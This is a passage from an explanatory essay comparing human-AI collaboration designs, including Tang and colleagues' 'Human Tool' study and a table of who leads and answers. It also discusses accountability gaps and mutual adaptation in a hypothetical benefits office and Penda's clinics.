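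*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) takes the position furthest from Shneiderman's. In its design, the AI plans the work and calls on a person for a skill, private information or permission, much as agents call on software. In the benefits office, the AI would process the application, ask the officer to phone the café, and request a signature at the end. Tang and colleagues say that the word "tool" describes how the system coordinates work and does not reduce the person's authority.

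A study of 32 people compared this design with an ordinary chatbot. Half of the participants planned trips and half outlined stories. The travel plans met 86.7 per cent of the requirements with the new design and 72.7 per cent with the chatbot. Independent readers also preferred the stories that people wrote with the new design. Participants found the story task less tiring with it, and several liked not having to manage the AI, but some felt "carried along". The study did not test the AI alone, so it does not show how much the people contributed.

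A benefits office that adopted this design would have the same problem as one that routes files by confidence, because if the AI had high confidence that July's wages were typical, nothing would trigger a question to the officer about the café.

The four positions differ over who leads, who answers for the result, and whether people and AI should adapt to each other:

| Position | Who leads | Who answers | Should both adapt? |
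|---|---|---|---|
| Shneiderman's supertools | The person | The person, with responsibility kept clear | The tool should mainly be predictable |
| Koon | The person, who also draws the conclusion | The person | Yes, under the person's direction |
| Gutoreva and colleagues | Each regulates the other, but people set the goals | People, within rules that cover the whole system | Yes, continuously |
| Tang and colleagues | The AI | The person, for decisions that need their authority | The AI fits its requests to a profile of the person |

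All four arrangements leave people answerable for decisions, but not equally able to explain them. An officer who chose the period and did the averaging with a supertool can explain the decision. If the AI planned every step and the officer only signed, the officer may know little more about the decision than the applicant does, and could become the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

Advocates of adaptation seldom mention that it can make the reviewer's mistakes more like the model's. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's answers moved towards the physicians', and in many other experiments people's answers moved towards the AI's. If both happen in the same office, the officers and the model will agree more often and catch fewer of each other's errors.

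Penda's clinicians and its AI also adapted to each other, but more slowly and with other people watching. Clinicians complained when the system recommended tests that their clinics could not perform, and Penda's staff rewrote the system's instructions. The staff also noticed that some clinicians were completing records after the patient had collected the medicine, too late for an alert to help. They coached these clinicians to fill in records during the visit.
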